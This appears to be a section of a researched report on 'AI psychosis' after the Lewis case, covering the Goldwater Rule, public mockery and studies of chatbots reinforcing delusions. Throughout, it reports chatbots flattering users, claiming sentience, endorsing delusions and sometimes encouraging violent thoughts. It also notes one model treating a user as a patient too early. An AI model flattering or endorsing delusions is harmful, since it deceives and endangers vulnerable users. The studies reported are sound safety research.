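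The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater Rule in 1973. It forbids members to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule covers every professional opinion, including the opinion that someone has no mental disorder. The rule therefore bars a member who doubts the common explanation from declaring Lewis well, just as it bars other members from declaring him ill. Members can still discuss psychiatric questions in general. Before the Lewis story, for example, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre told Futurism that people trust chatbots in a way they might not trust a human being.

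The association gives three reasons: evaluation requires consent, a sound opinion requires an examination and a medical history, and careless opinions can stigmatize people with mental illness. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) adds the profession's wish to be seen as scientific, and weighs it against a psychiatrist's right to speak from conscience. Other critics say that psychiatrists have a duty to warn the public about a dangerous politician. That argument hardly applies to Lewis, since he was not running for office and nobody had suggested that he was a danger to others.

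The rule binds only the association's members. The American Medical Association gives physicians similar guidance on diagnosis, and the president of the American Psychological Association has said the same of psychologists, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. None of this applies to investors, engineers or journalists, who made most of the comments about Lewis. The rule may apply to the psychiatrist Matthew Williams, who wrote on X that this "may be the first high-profile case of psychosis associated with AI". The comment is hedged but still looks like a professional opinion about a particular person. The coverage does not make clear whether Williams belongs to the association.

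The practical reason for restraint applies to everyone. The same few posts could come from people in very different situations:

- Mania is a period of unusually high mood or energy, often with very little sleep, and it can bring delusions. A clinician would want to know how the person had been sleeping and behaving for the past few weeks.
- Psychosis can also occur without mania. Here a clinician would ask about hallucinations, disordered thinking, drug use and family history.
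- Some people hold a strange conviction for decades while their work and marriage go well, like the relative with the theory of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's author thinks there is no sharp line between eccentricity and psychosis.
- In a stunt, the person does not hold the belief at all.

A post shows what someone claims. It leaves out nearly everything a clinician would use to tell these situations apart.

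This is a strong objection to the word "psychosis" but a much weaker one to the claim that ChatGPT reinforced a false belief. Anyone can check whether a law that ChatGPT cites exists, or whether its "records" appear only after a user supplies the vocabulary, without judging the user's health. A worried friend also doesn't need a diagnosis before calling. The software engineer Hish Bouabdallah asked Lewis's friends and family to check on him, and Jordan Burgess, who founded an AI startup, asked Lewis's friends to contact him directly.

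### Publicity and mockery

Many other people made jokes. One X user's post about the SCP Foundation giving a "techbro" "cyberpsychosis" received over 29,000 likes in three days, by Know Your Meme's count, while Austen Allred's polite warning to Lewis received 810 in five days. If Lewis was in a crisis, millions of strangers were watching it for entertainment, and he could not have meaningfully consented. Psychiatric News warns that psychiatrists' public pronouncements can strip people of their "humanity, dignity, and respect", and a viral joke can surely do the same.

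The attention may also have done harm by seeming to confirm Lewis's beliefs. He said that the system works through whispered concern, and to someone who believed that, widespread public worry would look like the system at work. Private contact from a friend carried some of the same risk, but it would not have exposed him to a public audience.

The case for coverage is that Lewis, a public figure, had made serious allegations in public and invited readers to try the prompts themselves. He was also an investor in OpenAI, whose product he was citing as evidence. Wilkins argued that a crisis linked to ChatGPT would be especially awkward for OpenAI, which in Wilkins's view had played down concerns about its users' mental health.

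This is a good argument for reporting the posts and testing how ChatGPT answers such prompts, but a weaker one for speculating about Lewis's health. Wilkins's first article did some of both. It acknowledged that judging a public figure's mental health "from afar" is delicate, but its headline said that Lewis appeared to be suffering a mental health crisis.

### Where the two sides part

Most doubters accept that ChatGPT can produce elaborate fiction and agree with its users, and most supporters of the common explanation accept that some users were unwell beforehand. The two sides disagree about whether the chatbot made Lewis surer of his belief or more willing to act on it, and about whether cases like his happen more often than they would by coincidence. Lewis's dated conversations and earlier writings might answer the first question. Answering the second would require evidence about many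 other users.

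## How often chatbots reinforce delusions, and with what harm

Since July 2025, researchers have gathered much of the evidence about other users that was missing from the debate over Lewis's screenshots. This evidence is strongest on what chatbots write to people with delusional beliefs, and much weaker on whether those replies make anyone ill and how many people this happens to.

### What chatbots wrote in real conversations

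*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes chat logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 behaviors, used a Google model to mark where each occurred, and checked 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time, so the percentages reported for each behavior are approximate.

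The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Users voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged these thoughts about a third of the time and discouraged them about a sixth of the time.

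Moore and colleagues studied only logs that showed signs of delusion, so their figures don't measure how chatbots treat everyone else, including people who try out a strange idea and drop it the next day. The figures do show that chatbots routinely reinforced delusions in the conversations studied.

### How newer models compare with GPT-4o

GPT-4o's behavior is no longer representative of ChatGPT's. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the same logs to newer models. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from 18 users and had every model answer each of the user's messages. The conversation history always contained the original chatbot's replies instead of the tested model's own, so all the models responded to the same conversation. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the answers.

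One category, "delusional", covers replies that endorse an implausible belief, but also replies in which the chatbot claims sentience, claims abilities it lacks, or talks of awakening or emergence. GPT-4o did one of these things in 50.3% of the scored replies. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test but no longer the company's latest. Newer models did not always do better. The rate was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, but 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for one version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

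Each additional 100 messages of earlier conversation raised the delusional rate by about four percentage points. In another comparison, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added.

The excerpts are harder than ordinary use because the researchers chose ones where the original chatbot had already misbehaved. But the test may also be too easy in one way, because it omits memory of other conversations. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, scored 86.2% on the delusional category, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o in the replay. Selecting for misbehavior would produce a gap like that by itself, but Moore and colleagues think memory and other features of the original products may also have contributed.

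In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond as someone slowly gets worse, which a replay can't show. They wrote 30 messages from an imaginary user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and whose odd experiences gradually turn into psychotic ideas, some about AI itself. In late 2025 they sent one message a day to each of 15 models. Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

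GPT-4o first did so on day 22. GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14, and three Claude 4.5 models between days 3 and 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Models that recognized the problem did not always act on it. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever told the user to step away from the chatbot, which even GPT-4o did once, on day 28. Sterna and colleagues also fault Claude Haiku 4.5 for the opposite error, treating the user as a patient and recommending disengagement on day 3, when the script had barely begun. Small differences between models mean little, because each model went through the script only once and the imaginary user could not react to good advice. It is harder to dismiss a difference as large as the one between Haiku 4.5, which recommended disengaging on day 3, and GPT-5.1, which never did.

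### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only careless people fall for a flattering chatbot. In the model, a user starts by giving a claim a 50% chance of being true. In each round the user voices an opinion, the chatbot reports one of two relevant facts, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the wrong way.

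If the user trusts the chatbot to pick facts at random, one report for the false claim multiplies its odds by

(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

If the chatbot gives twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, the user's odds on the claim are multiplied by 1.5¹², or about 130, and their confidence rises from 50% to just over 99%. An impartial chatbot rarely produces such an imbalance, but a sycophantic one can, because it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. As the user becomes more confident in the false claim, they voice it more often.

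Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Even when it flattered only a tenth of the time, significantly more users reached that confidence than with an impartial chatbot.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select which facts to present. A fact picked at random supports the false claim 40% of the time, but with two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how sycophantic it was, came to believe the false claim much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot.

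The title slightly overstates the result. The user who goes wrong half the time reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If a user's expectations about the chatbot are accurate on average and the user starts at 50% confidence, probability theory limits the chance of reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood to about one conversation in 99. A small risk can still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the model leaves out friends, newspapers and other sources that might correct a person, and it describes false belief, not psychosis.

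### Memory and the taste for agreement

In the common explanation of Lewis's posts, ChatGPT's memory kept the theme going. Two studies have tested whether a model becomes more agreeable when it is given information about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked several models for personal advice with and without a profile drawn from those conversations. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

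The second study, by researchers at Meta, is larger but relies on invented users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and counted only unwarranted agreement. Putting a matching user profile just before the message raised unwarranted agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. A long history is therefore not enough to make a model agreeable, because the content of the history matters too.

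Both studies make the memory step more plausible, at least for some models. But neither measured delusions or tested GPT-4o inside ChatGPT with its own memory switched on, so the size of the effect in Lewis's account is unknown.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also weaken the argument that training on human ratings inevitably teaches flattery. They examined three public datasets in which people choose the better of two or more replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. These results don't rule out that human ratings taught flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they suggest that the choice of raters and questions makes a large difference.

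### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

A chatbot can endorse a delusion without having caused it. *You're Not Crazy*, the case report from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is one of the most detailed clinical accounts. It describes a 26-year-old woman who had no history of psychosis or mania but did have depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant. She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Among other things, she wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

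ChatGPT warned a woman that it could never replace her dead brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But after she gave it more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy", it listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her.

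The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication and came back three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while traveling and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had since switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

*You're Not Crazy* draws on the patient's chat logs, which show ChatGPT encouraging her delusion as it grew. The logs can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. Sleep loss and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis, and she had both in each episode. Her relapse doesn't isolate ChatGPT's effect, because nearly all the other factors returned at the same time. Her case does show that technical knowledge doesn't guarantee protection, since she had worked with language models and understood them well.

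In a larger study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a psychotic-disorder diagnosis and whose notes mentioned AI. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis, which they call "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

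Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the ordinary users and 29% of those with delusions about AI. Using the four roles that Torous and colleagues proposed, the study's raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six, and as a catalyst, bringing on symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three. The 61% is therefore not the share of cases that a chatbot started.

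Many of the first-episode patients already had other psychiatric problems. Sixteen of the 28 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients had been.

Case reports and case series like these can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis, for several reasons:

- The illness may come first and lead to the chatbot use, as Masley argued about the press reports.
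- The study has no comparison group of similar people who avoided chatbots.
- The raters put patients in the "AI psychosis" group because chatbot use seemed to make them worse. The group can't then serve as proof that it did.
- Doctors may ask about recent habits more carefully when a patient first becomes psychotic, which would inflate the share of first episodes.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a period covering just over half of the study. This timing suggests a link, but ChatGPT also gained many users over that period, and doctors heard more about the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation and call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, similarly concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish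 that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" for the same reason.

Some people clearly use chatbots during psychotic episodes. The chatbots probably make some of those episodes worse, because the logs contain replies that argue for the delusion, and psychiatrists have long considered it risky to leave such beliefs unchallenged. The evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic consists of a few cases, most of which have other possible explanations.

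### How many people

Two estimates from 2025 are often set side by side, though they measure different things. The first comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among people close to them, meaning themselves, their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed that this came to about 150 people per respondent:

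77 / (4,156 × 150) = 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, Alexander treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. Many of these people had a history of psychosis or other risk factors, and others had picked up odd ideas but otherwise seemed fine. Of the 60 cases he could classify, only six involved someone with no known risk factor who now seemed fully psychotic. Counting only those six gave a stricter rate of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

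To check the method, Alexander asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. But it is much easier to know a friend's name than to know whether the friend is psychotic, let alone why. The strict rate is also based on only six secondhand descriptions. Alexander offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

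The second estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October. The company estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The percentage therefore comes to

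0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the same figure. It covers anyone whose messages show the signs, whatever the cause and however ChatGPT responded, so it is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and gets sensible advice counts the same as someone whom ChatGPT has encouraged. Many people with schizophrenia must use ChatGPT, since Masley's figure of 24 million people with the condition is 0.3% of the world's population, more than four times OpenAI's percentage.

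Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that detecting rare conditions produces false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people has a condition, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy people. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI has not published its own error rate.

The estimate could also miss harm, because an exchange may not look like an emergency if a user calmly asks for a sealed file and ChatGPT writes one. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 wouldn't give a reliable yearly total, because the same people may appear in more than one week.

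Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 28 patients out of 215,712 or 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's. This is probably a coincidence, because their figure is the share of one hospital system's mental health patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in everyday traffic.

No published figure yet shows how many people's mental health has worsened because of a chatbot. The survey comes closest because it includes direct questions about AI psychosis, but it relies on friends to judge the cause.

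### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reply to Futurism about Lewis in July 2025 was general. By early September the company had been more specific, acknowledging that its safeguards become less reliable as conversations get longer, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). It also planned to extend its interventions beyond acute self-harm to other kinds of mental distress.

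The October announcement described an update to GPT-5 made with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI changed its written rules to say that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. It also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. In one example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do that, offers ways to calm down and suggests talking to someone.

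OpenAI's clinicians compared 677 responses in difficult mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, up from 27% for the August version. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But outside researchers also found that later GPT-5 models handle delusional users better than GPT-4o, so the improvement is probably real.

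In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also reported that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding. According to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Now Tracks Mental Health Red Flags Across Full Conversations*, ChatGPT now follows warning signs, including those of psychosis and mania, across a whole conversation, whereas it previously treated each message largely in isolation.

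OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets adults name someone for the company to alert in a crisis. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the conversation, and if they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. The feature covers only self-harm, so a delusion that involved no such talk would not trigger an alert.

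Its value also depends on whether the reviewers can keep up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must read through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep pace with the disturbing ones.
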